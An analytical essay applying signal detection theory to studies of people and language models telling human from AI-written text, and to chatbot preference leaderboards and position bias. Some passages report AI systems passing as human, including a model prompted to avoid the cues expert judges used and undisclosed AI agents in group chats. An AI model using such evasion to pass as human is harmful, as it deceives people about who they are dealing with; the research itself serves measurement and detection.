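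The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which profiles readers would judge to be human, and used these to select high-scoring AI-generated profiles. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles by real people, which gives a d' of −0.36. The selection had only favoured features that readers wrongly associate with people, and the language models had not become any better at writing like a person. Similarly, psychologists have found that people judge some computer-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces.

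Cues can also lose their validity over time. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, length was the best cue for recognising GPT-4, and people used it correctly. Unlike GPT-4's answers, GPT-5's were not longer than people's, but people still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which now worked better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between the weights people gave the cues and the valid weights fell from 0.70 with GPT-4's answers to 0.35 with GPT-5's when people were looking for the human. GPT-5 as a judge reached 0.92.

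Judges' explanations are not a reliable guide to the cues they use. GPT-5 cited greater detail and readability as signs of AI in its explanations, but treated both as signs of a human author in its verdicts. People described their own cues more accurately, though far from perfectly.

Detection software can misuse cues the same way people do. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues with seven detectors and 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called only 38.7% of the essays human. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure rose to 88.4%. If we count the edited essays as machine text, the detectors had a d' of about −1.5.

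Several of these detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model. Machine text is often more predictable than human text, but people with smaller vocabularies also tend to write more predictably. Other researchers built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported almost perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. So both the validity of a cue and d' depend on which people and machines the study compares.

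### Inside a language model

With human judges, researchers have to infer from the verdicts how the judges used a cue. If the judge is a language model, researchers can inspect its internal states to check whether it represented the information but failed to reflect it in the verdict. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam did this with six open-weight models and three sets of German texts: chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

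For each model, Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell human from AI texts using only the numbers the model computes while processing them. He then asked the model directly whether a human or an AI had written the text, and used the difference in probability between the two answers as a confidence rating. He also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. The last column shows the lowest and highest d' among the finished assistant versions of the six models.

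| Texts | Word-frequency classifier | Probes (median) | The models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | Nearly perfect | 2.66 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | Nearly perfect | 3.70 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

Both the texts and the models' internal states contained the valid cues, but the models' answers barely reflected them or reflected them with the wrong sign. People reached an AUC of 0.82 on the chat messages (a d' of about 1.3), so the information in those messages was easy enough for them to use.

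Laubrock also compared each finished assistant with its base model, the version before the developers trained it to follow instructions. On the same prompt, this training lowered d' in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. To find out where the change happened, he transferred internal states from one version of a model to the other. In a model called Apertus, d' on the textbook summaries was 0.43 before the first stage of this training and −0.04 after it. Halfway through the network, giving the trained version the base model's states for the text did not raise d' (−0.11), but giving it the base model's states for the question that followed the text raised d' to 0.41. This is direct evidence for a failure of readout, though in the lower layers of Apertus the states for the text also contributed.

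The models' errors on the chat messages seem to come from a stereotype of AI writing. Most of the finished assistants treated long words, many nouns and low readability as signs of AI. Those signs might work for essays, but the AI messages in this set differed from the human ones in having a more varied vocabulary and relying more on verbs. A probe trained on the newspaper texts made a similar mistake and tended to rank the human and AI chat messages in reverse, with a d' of about −0.5.

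Further training can also make a model's answers better or worse. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training data. Its answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on the chat messages. Learning valid cues from one kind of text may thus make a judge worse at another, and there is no obvious reason why this should be true only of language models.

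When Laubrock's prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion moved by an average of 1.19, always towards "AI". Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. In about a third of cases, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares, so any shift in its criterion could not be seen. Signal detection theory therefore describes these judges fairly well, but not exactly.

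When the stated odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. The base models shifted by only 6 to 51% of that amount, so they underreacted, as people did in the deepfake experiment. Five of the six finished assistants overreacted, shifting by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The wording also had a large effect. One model's log-odds shifted by 10.65 when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first.

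These were small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-5's results in the study by Zhao and colleagues show that a stronger model can be an excellent judge, but GPT-5 also had an easier task because it could compare two answers to the same question.

### Models and readers as judges of conversations

In an inverted Turing test, a language model reads the transcript of a conversation and judges whether the witness was human. In a displaced test, a person who did not take part in the conversation does the same. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports both tests, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the model judges. The models and the human readers were both less accurate than the original interrogators. All three kinds of judge rated the most successful version of GPT-4 as human more often than they did real people, so d' was negative.

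The readers and models had the interrogators' questions and the witnesses' replies, so they had most of the information that the interrogators had, apart from details such as the timing of replies. But they could not ask their own questions to test a suspicion, and an interrogator who has asked a question for a reason probably also knows better how to interpret the answer.

Being able to ask questions does not help every judge. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions. Across 238 tests, they recognised an AI participant as AI only three times. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) appears to describe the same study but gives the number of tests as 98, which may be the number with an AI participant. If so, the pass rate was 97%. This may be partly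 because the judges had a very lenient criterion for calling a participant human, like the commercial models in Laubrock's pilot study.

### Does a trained classifier make a fair comparison?

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is the largest comparison of human and software judges, and its results are more complicated. It reports 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges, covering three language tasks and three visual ones. In the language tasks, judges saw an image caption, a one-word association or a conversation, and said whether a human or a machine had produced it. The software judge was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, that used numerical representations of the words or sentences. The values of d' and c below are calculated from the published rates.

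| Task and judge | People judged human | Machines judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, human judges | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| Captions, classifier | 72% | 17% | 1.54 | +0.19 |
| Conversations, human judges | 66% | 53% | 0.34 | −0.24 |
| Conversations, classifier | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Word associations, human judges | 58% | 53% | 0.13 | −0.14 |

The classifier did better than people even though it never saw the captions' images and saw only single sentences of the conversations. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, was the hardest machine for people to recognise in conversations but the easiest for the classifier, so people must have been responding to something other than the features the classifier used to identify it.

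But the classifier had learned from far more labelled examples than the people had. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the small number of examples that people had seen with feedback, it kept its lead only with word associations. People did better with captions, and the two were about equal with conversations.

The retraining changes what we can conclude about people, since part of their disadvantage was a lack of practice with these particular machines. But the captions must still have differed, because the classifier could not otherwise have separated them, however it was trained. The same applies to Zhao and colleagues' classifier, which also learned from labelled pairs, while each person gave a single verdict without feedback.

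Practice does not always make people better at recognising AI text, though. Feedback produced only small, non-significant gains in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and neither feedback nor payment for correct answers helped readers of the self-presentations. Feedback did help people who judged the pairs of Czech passages. Some people also become very good at recognising AI text through their own long experience.

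Live questioning made a much larger difference than feedback did. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, the judges identified every machine correctly. Some of this success had little to do with conversation quality, because the model sometimes refused questions by saying it was an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. When the machine was a Llama model that lacked such safeguards, judges made mistakes, but they recognised it more often the longer they talked to it.

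### Is an ordinary judge good enough?

One reasonable objection to measuring people against an ideal observer is that it doesn't show how many people a machine would deceive. For that question, a judge's failure to use differences in the text counts just as much as a lack of differences. A fraudster's chatbot has to convince ordinary people, and it doesn't matter to the victim whether a classifier with twelve features would have caught it. Jones and Bergen discuss the criticism that the Turing test may be too easy because judges are fallible, and in their earlier work they argue that it remains useful as a measure of deception.

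This is a good defence of Turing tests as a measure of risk, provided the judges and the situation resemble those in which the deception would happen. A test with fallible judges cannot support the stronger claim that a machine's writing is indistinguishable from a person's, and GPT-4.5's win rate contradicts that claim for its conversations.

The cause of the deception also affects what can be done about it. If human and AI texts differ but people misread the differences, software could warn readers, or people could learn better cues until the next model makes those cues useless. Neither will help much if the texts hardly differ. Jakesch and colleagues suggest changing the text instead, by giving AI systems a recognisable "accent" so that people's intuitions about what sounds human are correct again.

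## How much do judges differ in telling machines from people?

Reviews usually conclude that people can't tell human and AI work apart. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, collected 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, most on text and the rest on images and voices. Seventeen of the studies, with 2,285 participants, concluded that people were not reliably better than chance. Of the 24 accuracy figures for text, only two were clearly above 50%. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 deepfake papers with 86,155 participants, reports an average accuracy of 52% for text and 55.5% overall.

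The results behind these averages vary widely. Accuracy in the studies that Ramos collected ranges from 28% to 100%, and the confidence interval for text in the meta-analysis runs from 37% to 66%.

Some of the summary figures also understate what people can do. Ramos calculated confidence intervals from the number of judges rather than verdicts, as if each judge had given only one. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate at identifying AI-written personal statements. By this method, the interval for two judges with 98% accuracy runs from 33% to 100%, so the study doesn't count as better than chance. We can't infer much about assessors in general from two people, but these two could clearly recognise the statements.

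Other figures don't separate ability from bias. The 28% is the chance that a language instructor recognised a machine translation as one. It covers only machine texts, so a leaning towards "human" could have produced it. The meta-analysis reports that people had a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which it calls worse than chance. But if people detect 39% of the fakes and are right 55.5% of the time overall, they must call about 72% of the real items real, assuming equal numbers of each. That gives a d' of about 0.3 and a clear leaning towards "real".

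### Groups that do much better

Two studies found groups of people who do far better than these averages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues had 19 annotators judge nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, and their average accuracy was 87.6%. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer gave 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI, to five freelancers to judge. All five regularly use language models for writing or editing. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

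Part of the difference comes from the format. Most of Wang and colleagues' annotators saw a human text and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. If all the verdicts had been on pairs, 87.6% accuracy would correspond to a d' of 1.63, and an unbiased judge with that d' would classify single texts correctly about 79% of the time.

Wang and colleagues report that a Russian annotator correctly judged 100% of news articles shown in pairs but only 80% of academic summaries shown singly, and they attribute part of this gap to the format. Under the same conversion, a judge who gets 80% of single texts right should get 88% of pairs right, which suggests that the format explains about 8 of the 20 points.

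The kind of text also matters a great deal. One annotator got 92.7% of Arabic news pairs right, while another got only 50.7% of Vietnamese Wikipedia pairs right, though both were native speakers with research experience in detecting machine text. The annotators often recognised machine texts by their bullet points and Markdown symbols. The human texts were plain blocks, possibly because of how the researchers had collected and converted them. These formatting differences make the task easier but reveal little about the writing itself.

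When the annotators wrote new prompts asking the same models to avoid such signs, their accuracy fell to an average of 72.5% on 13 of the datasets. Their d' roughly halved, from 1.63 to 0.85, even though they had more practice by then.

Longer texts give judges more evidence. The texts that Chein and colleagues showed one at a time averaged about 50 words, and accuracy on AI texts was about 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra word. The articles in Russell and colleagues' study had up to 1,000 words. If every passage added independent evidence, d' would grow with the square root of the text's length, so a text 20 times as long could raise a d' of 0.4 to 1.8.

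But longer texts help only judges who know what to look for. Russell and colleagues gave the first 60 articles to four other people who either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They judged 48% of the human articles and 43% of the AI articles to be human-written, a d' of 0.13. The five frequent users had a d' of about 3.3 on the same articles.

This comparison holds the texts constant, so the difference must come from the judges. Experience probably explains much of it. Russell and colleagues began with five people of varied backgrounds, one of whom edited AI-generated text every day and did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The researchers chose these four before testing them, so they could not have selected people who had just scored well by luck.

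Still, nine people are a small sample, and people who choose to work with AI text may differ from others in more than experience. All participants were also asked to explain each verdict in a paragraph, which may have made them read more carefully than people taking a quick online survey.

Short training has helped much less than this kind of experience. Dibia cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on text by OpenAI's GPT-3 to only about 55%. *As good as chance* reports an average accuracy of 65% in studies that tried to help participants, but that help included AI assistance and deepfakes with exaggerated flaws, and it worked best for video. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Overall accuracy was about 59%, and practice during the task improved it by only 0.1 to 0.2%.

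### Are some judges more able or just more suspicious?

The table shows d' and c for the five frequent users across all 300 articles. Russell and colleagues count "AI" as the positive answer, so both measures are calculated here from converted rates.

| Judge | People judged human | Machines judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.34 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.35 | 0.00 |
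| 3 | 98.0% | 40.7% | 2.29 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 2.7% | 3.49 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 3.72 | −0.36 |

Judges 1, 4 and 5 are about equally good at telling machines from people, since the differences between their d' values could be due to chance. Judge 2 is worse at it. Judge 3 has nearly the same d' as Judge 2 but let more than three times as many machines pass, apparently because Judge 3 used a much more lenient criterion.

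Judge 3's results by batch suggest another explanation, which is that the later AI articles were harder to detect. In the first three batches, Judge 3 caught 93% of the AI articles and called 98% of the human articles human, a d' of 3.5. The fourth batch used a newer OpenAI model, o1-Pro, and Judge 3 called 25 of its 30 articles human. In the fifth batch, o1-Pro was also given a guide to the signs that the five judges looked for and told to avoid them, and Judge 3 called all 30 of its articles human.

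Judge 3 called 59 of the 60 human-written articles in those two batches human, almost the same share as before, so the judge had probably not become more lenient. The new AI articles seemed more human to this judge, who took contractions and slang, both of which o1-Pro used, as signs of a human author. The other four judges still caught at least 86% of the AI articles in each batch. Even a judge who is very good at spotting one model's writing may therefore fail with the next model.

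One person's readiness to say "human" can also change with the material. A single annotator judged all 900 of the Arabic tweets in Wang and colleagues' study, a third of them by people and the rest by two models. The overall accuracy of 50.1% looks like guessing, but the answers varied a lot by dialect:

| Dialect | People judged human | Machines judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52% | 44% | 0.20 | +0.05 |
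| Moroccan | 54% | 49% | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Levantine | 69% | 64% | 0.15 | −0.43 |
| Gulf | 81% | 71% | 0.33 | −0.73 |

The d' values are all low, and chance could explain the differences between them, but the differences in c are too large for chance to explain. The annotator was much more willing to accept Gulf tweets than Egyptian ones, whether people or models wrote them, so the models' much higher pass rate in Gulf Arabic doesn't show that they write it more convincingly than Egyptian Arabic.

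Some studies of individual differences can't separate sensitivity from criterion because they include too few human texts. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, used JudgeGPT, an online platform where people rate short news texts on one scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and another from "fake" to "legitimate". They sorted participants by their average ratings into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones.

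In signal detection terms, these groups differ in criterion. It is hard to say whether they also differ in sensitivity, because machines wrote about 98% of the texts. If participants judged each text equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 verdicts were on human texts. That is far too few to support the study's conclusion that people cannot tell machine texts from human ones, because it leaves the estimate of sensitivity uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

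Loth and colleagues also report that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35). But nearly every text in the study came from a machine, so accuracy was almost the same as readiness to say "machine". The people familiar with fake news may only have been more inclined to suspect a machine.

The division into two groups is also uncertain. The study had 1,054 participants, so they gave 2.2 verdicts each on average. (The paper also says that everyone judged at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 verdicts.) An average of two ratings varies a lot by chance, and k-means, the clustering method Loth and colleagues used, divides any set of averages into as many groups as the researcher chooses. It would produce "Skeptics" and "Believers" even if all the participants had the same criterion.

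In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a survey in which 390 Japanese readers each judged seven machine texts and one human text. They used the readers' explanations to distinguish four strategies, ranging from pure intuition to a search for broader patterns in the text. Readers who looked for broader patterns were somewhat more accurate, though still close to chance. Because seven of the eight texts were machine-written, their advantage could again come from a greater readiness to suspect a machine. Each reader also judged only one human text, which is too few to give a usable hit rate for any reader.

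### How pooling makes machines look more human

Most studies pool the verdicts of many judges, which lowers d' if the judges have different criteria. Suppose two judges each have a d' of 1.5 for a machine. One is trusting (c = −1) and the other is suspicious (c = +1), and both judge the same number of people and machines.

| Judge | People judged human | Machines judged human | All verdicts correct |
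|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 96% | 60% | 68% |
| Suspicious | 40% | 4% | 68% |
| Both together | 68% | 32% | 68% |

The combined rates give a d' of 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94, although each judge has a d' of at least 1.5. The combined c is 0, so the pair looks like a single unbiased judge of modest ability. Combining the rates therefore makes the machine seem harder to tell from a person than it is for either judge.

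We can calculate the loss for a whole group if the judges' cut-offs follow a normal curve. A judge says "human" when the evidence minus the cut-off is above zero. The evidence has a variance of 1. If the cut-offs have a standard deviation of τ across judges, the difference has a variance of 1 + τ², so

pooled d' = d' / √(1 + τ²)

With a τ of 0.5, the pooled d' is 11% too low, and with a τ of 1 it is 29% too low.

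In the 2024 two-party test by Jones and Bergen, each interrogator gave one verdict, so nobody can estimate τ from the data. If τ was 1, the typical interrogator's d' was 0.48 for GPT-4 and 1.71 for ELIZA, rather than the pooled values of 0.34 and 1.21. Pooling doesn't change which machine did better, because it reduces both values by the same factor. It also can't turn a positive d' into a negative one, so it doesn't explain cases where judges call machines human more often than they call people human.

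A three-party test avoids the loss because a judge's general leaning towards "human" doesn't affect the result. The trusting and the suspicious judge would each pick the person 86% of the time, whereas the pooled d' of 0.94 implies only 75%. So judges may appear more able in a three-party test simply because the two-party result was pooled.

Combining answers from judges who differ in ability can also distort results. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people judge whether arguments are valid, gives an example with two people, one much better at the task than the other. Each has a symmetrical ROC curve, but the curve for their combined answers is asymmetrical. The combined curve implies that the evidence for valid arguments has a standard deviation of 1.32, although the true value is 1 for both people. In a study of AI text, an ROC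 slope below 1 could similarly seem to show that human texts vary more than machine texts, when the slope might actually result from differences in the judges' ability.

An alternative to pooling is to calculate d' for each judge and average the results. Chein and colleagues did this and report an average of 0.40, while their pooled rates (61% of human texts and 47% of AI texts judged human) give 0.35. In *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (1997), Hautus found through simulations that the average was less biased when each person had completed many trials, but the pooled value was less biased when each had completed few.

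### Real differences or chance?

Judges with the same ability will get different scores on a short test. To find out how much judges differ in ability, we first need to know how much their scores would differ by chance.

The z value of a rate near 50% has a variance of about 1.57/n when the rate is based on n texts. A judge's d' combines two such z values, so with n human and n machine texts its variance is about 3.14/n and its standard error about 1.8/√n. The standard error is therefore about 0.8 with five texts of each kind, 0.4 with 20 and 0.18 with 100.

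Chein and colleagues had each participant judge 48 texts by people and 48 by ChatGPT, which is more than most studies use. The participants' d' values had a standard deviation of 0.56. Chance alone would produce one of about 0.26. Because variances add, the standard deviation of true ability is √(0.56² − 0.26²), or about 0.50.

So most of the variation among these people reflected real differences in ability. If ability follows a normal curve, about 12% of them had a true d' above 1, and about a fifth had one below zero, which means they tended to mistake machines for people and people for machines. In the study, all of the top 10% scored above 1, but some of these scores must have been partly luck. High scores usually overstate ability somewhat, so the best estimate of true d' for someone who scored 1.2 is about 1.0.

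Chein and colleagues also looked for traits that predict ability. Participants attempted nine visual puzzles from Raven's matrices, a common test of abstract reasoning. Those who solved all nine had a d' 0.81 higher than the model predicts for someone who solved none. Empathy made no difference.

Heavy users of smartphones and social media called more AI texts human, but the study found no significant link between heavy use and d' (p = 0.083). These users may be worse at telling AI texts from human ones, or just more willing to call a text human. The analysis left out seven people who had chosen the same answer more than 90% of the time. This common filter for inattentive participants also removes the people with the most extreme criteria, so the results understate how much people differ.

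After quality checks, Kalashnikova and colleagues had about 37 verdicts per person. If everyone had the same 59% chance of being right on each verdict, about a third of them would score below 51% or above 67% by chance, so a ranking of these participants would largely reflect luck. Averages for larger groups are more reliable, and the study reports that some personal characteristics, though not age, affected accuracy.

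The problem is greatest in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, which concludes that people are uniformly poor at recognising AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues had 786 people work on a task for ten minutes in three-member text chats. Some groups included one or two AI agents, which the researchers did not tell participants. Afterwards, each participant classified each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

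Overall d' was 0.117, with a confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The conversations contained plenty of evidence of which participant was the AI, since a statistical model that used features such as word choice and tone picked it out in 95% of the groups with two people and one AI.

Yan and colleagues describe the participants' leaning towards "human" as slight because another measure of bias, β, was close to 1. But β compares the heights of the people's and machines' curves at the criterion. When d' is near zero, the two curves almost coincide, so β is close to 1 wherever the criterion lies. The value of c is about −0.54 with "not sure" counted as "human", as in the published rates, and about −0.38 without the "not sure" answers. Neither value is especially slight, and one would expect such a leaning from people who had no reason to suspect an AI.

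Yan and colleagues calculated d' for each participant and found a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.697. They took this as evidence that the low overall d' did not hide a minority of good detectors.

Two verdicts per person are too few to support that conclusion. Under the log-linear correction, a participant who gives definite answers about one AI and one human teammate can only get a d' of −1.35, 0 or +1.35, so even someone who never makes a mistake gets 1.35. Hautus found in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* that this correction always underestimates d', and the effect is extreme with so few verdicts.

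If everyone had guessed, saying "AI" about 30% of the time, the standard deviation would have been about 0.87. The observed value, 0.697, is smaller, perhaps because people tended to give the same answer for both teammates, as they would if some were readier than others to say "AI".

The overall rates would also be the same if a skilled 4% of participants had recognised every teammate correctly and the rest had guessed, calling 29% of their teammates AI. The study found no link between individual d' and knowledge of AI, but such a link would be very hard to detect with individual scores this noisy. The result is good evidence that the average participant could not tell AI teammates from human ones, but it provides very little evidence about the best participants.

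The surest way to separate real differences between judges from chance is to collect more verdicts from each judge. With enough verdicts, researchers can also calculate each judge's d' separately for two halves of the texts. If the judges differ only by chance, those who do well on one half will do no better than the others on the second. The five batches in Russell and colleagues' study allow a similar check. Judge 5 caught 28 of the 30 AI articles in every batch, which is very unlikely to be luck. If each judge has given only a moderate number of verdicts, researchers can use a hierarchical model to estimate how much ability and criterion vary across the group.

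### What a majority vote adds

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can correct many of them. Five unbiased judges with a d' of 1 are each right 69% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.9. Averaging their ratings instead of counting votes would raise this to 87%, because ratings also reflect how strong each judge's evidence was.

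Russell and colleagues' five judges made between 12 and 64 mistakes each on the 300 articles, and their majority vote made one. If their mistakes in each batch had been independent, we would expect the majority to make one or two. The judges do seem to have relied on different signs. Only Judge 1 noticed that the AI articles kept using the same names, with at least 63% of those by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioning an Emily or a Sarah. Judge 4 paid more attention to flow, and Judge 5 to whether the quotations sounded natural. So the majority vote could stay accurate despite Judge 3's complete failure on the last batch.

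This was slightly better than the best software in the study, a commercial detector called Pangram, which made about five mistakes. But each judge received $2 per article, so five opinions cost $10. That price might be reasonable before accusing someone of misconduct, but it is too high for moderating a forum.

Taking a majority vote doesn't help when all the judges are guessing, and it makes their verdicts less accurate when they share a misconception. In *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, students who read Turing test transcripts judged a language model with a persona prompt to be human 84% of the time and real people to be human 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five students would judge the model human 97% of the time and real people human 87% of the time, and d' would fall from −0.38 to about −0.7.

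A majority vote also strengthens a bias that the judges share. Suppose five judges each have a d' of 1 and a strong tendency to answer "human", with a c of −1. Individually they let 69% of machines pass, but by majority vote they let 83% pass. The vote raises their d' to about 1.9 but lowers their accuracy from 62% to 59%. This group would do better to require all five votes before calling a witness human. Only 16% of machines would then pass, along with 71% of people, and accuracy would rise to 78%.

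## How does the analysis carry over to judging which answer is better?

In a Turing test, the experimenter knows which witness is the person, so every verdict is right or wrong. But when people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, there is no correct vote, so if 60% prefer system A and 40% prefer system B, we can't say the 40% made a mistake.

The forced-choice calculation still works, but the scale now measures how much the judge likes an answer. The d' between systems A and B is the distance between the average positions of their answers on that scale. A negative d' now means only that judges like B's answers better than A's, not that they have misread a cue.

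d' is still measured in standard deviations of the judges' impressions, so it shrinks when those impressions vary more. Suppose A wins 80% of votes among careful judges, which gives a d' of 1.19. If half the votes instead come from people who click at random, A wins only 65% and d' falls to 0.54, although the answers are the same. In a Turing test we would attribute this drop to the judges, but in a preference vote it looks the same as a smaller difference in quality.

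### Thurstone's model

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published this model in 1927, long before signal detection theory. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) summarises its assumptions. They match those of the forced-choice model, but the objects compared can be anything people have opinions about, from foods to public policies.

Let the judge's liking for A's answers follow a normal curve with mean μA and standard deviation σA, and likewise for B. If the two impressions are independent, the same reasoning as for the three-party test gives

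win rate of A = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of the function z. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both standard deviations are equal. If we set them to 1, the difference between the means is d' and

win rate of A = Φ(d'/√2)

Solving for d' gives √2 · z(win rate), which is the three-party test formula with the win rate in place of the proportion correct.

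In the general version, a win rate depends on both the gap between the two averages and the standard deviations. If A's average is 1 above B's and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of votes. If A is less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2, it wins only 67%. Someone who saw only the 67% and assumed equal standard deviations would calculate a d' of 0.63 and underestimate how far A's average is above B's.

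### The Bradley-Terry model

Most chatbot leaderboards use a different formula. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry made it popular in 1952, according to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017). Each system has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. A system with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 in 75% of votes. If β is the logarithm of the strength, then

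win rate of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

and βA − βB is the logarithm of A's odds of winning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, fits these values to all its votes and rescales them to resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points, so a difference of 1 in β is about 174 points.

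*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) compares the two formulas, which differ only in the curve that turns a difference into a win rate. The curve is normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley and Terry.

| Win rate | d' (Thurstone) | Difference in β (Bradley-Terry) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 70 |
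| 70% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 798 |

Up to a win rate of 90%, the difference in β is between 1.1 and 1.25 times d', so the two models give practically the same scale in different units. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical and gives easier computation as one reason for preferring Bradley-Terry.

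The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models diverge when they predict votes between very unequal systems. Suppose A beats B in 90% of votes and B beats C in 90%. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds (9 × 9 = 81) and predicts that C will beat A about 12 times in 1,000. Thurstone's model adds the d' values and predicts about 5 times in 1,000. It would take thousands of votes to find out which prediction is closer, and few people need that precision.

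### Position bias as a criterion

We can measure position bias in preference votes as in a three-party test, with "first" as the positive response and answer A in the role of the correct choice. Suppose a judge chooses the first answer 97.7% of the time when A comes first and 84.1% of the time when B comes first. The z values are 2 and 1, which give a d' of (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.71 and a c of −(2 + 1)/2 = −1.5, a very strong bias towards the first position. A judge with the same d' but no position bias would choose A in Φ(0.71/√2) = Φ(0.5), or 69%, of votes.

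The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This judge chooses A 97.7% of the time when A is first and 15.9% when A is second, an average of 57%. A's lead shrinks from about 140 Elo points to 48 because position decides most of this judge's votes, and those votes split evenly between the two systems. In the extreme case, a judge who always picks the first text gives every system a score of 50%, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) points out.

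*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for the Bradley-Terry model. Removing position bias requires averaging the log-odds from the two answer orders instead of the percentages. If there is any position bias, averaging the percentages pulls the win rate towards 50%, but it never changes which system is ahead.

Averaged percentages are therefore enough to determine which of two systems a judge prefers, but they can mislead when different judges have compared different pairs. If the strongly biased judge compares A with C and an unbiased judge compares B with C, A may win 57% of its comparisons and B 60%. B then looks better than A, although A would have won 69% without the bias.

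When the bias is strong, the corrected figure depends a lot on how the bias is modeled. For the same judge, the Bradley-Terry correction gives A a win rate of 74% instead of 69%. The judge might also be choosing the first answer without reading in some votes and judging fairly in the others. To produce the uncorrected percentages, the judge would have to skip the reading in 82% of votes and choose A in 87% of the rest. A is the preferred system under all three explanations, but the size of its lead differs.

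The estimates differ much less when the bias is milder. If the judge chooses the first answer 75% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when B does, the simple average puts A's win rate at 65%. Both statistical corrections give 66%, and the explanation based on unread answers gives 69%.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the bias even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose voters always see A before B, B before C, and C before A. If the system shown first wins each time, the results fit a bias towards the first position but no ranking of the three systems. Cai and colleagues work out which sets of comparisons allow the bias to be estimated. It can't be estimated if a study compares every new system with the same baseline and always shows the baseline second, because a bias towards the first position would look exactly like a weak baseline.

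### How large is position bias in people?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare two answers to each request. Overall, the annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Their ratings cancelled out in the rest.

This difference may come from answer quality rather than position bias. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In Thurstone's model, a preference for the second position and slightly better second answers both shift the judges' impressions by a constant amount, so votes in a single order cannot separate them. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness. The second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This fits with the second answers being better, but the annotators saw both answers when rating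 them, so order could have influenced the ratings too.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three native speakers judging each pair of answers. They repeated 10% of the pairs with the order of the answers swapped. On average, both the human verdicts and those of a GPT-4 judge stayed the same in over 90% of these cases.

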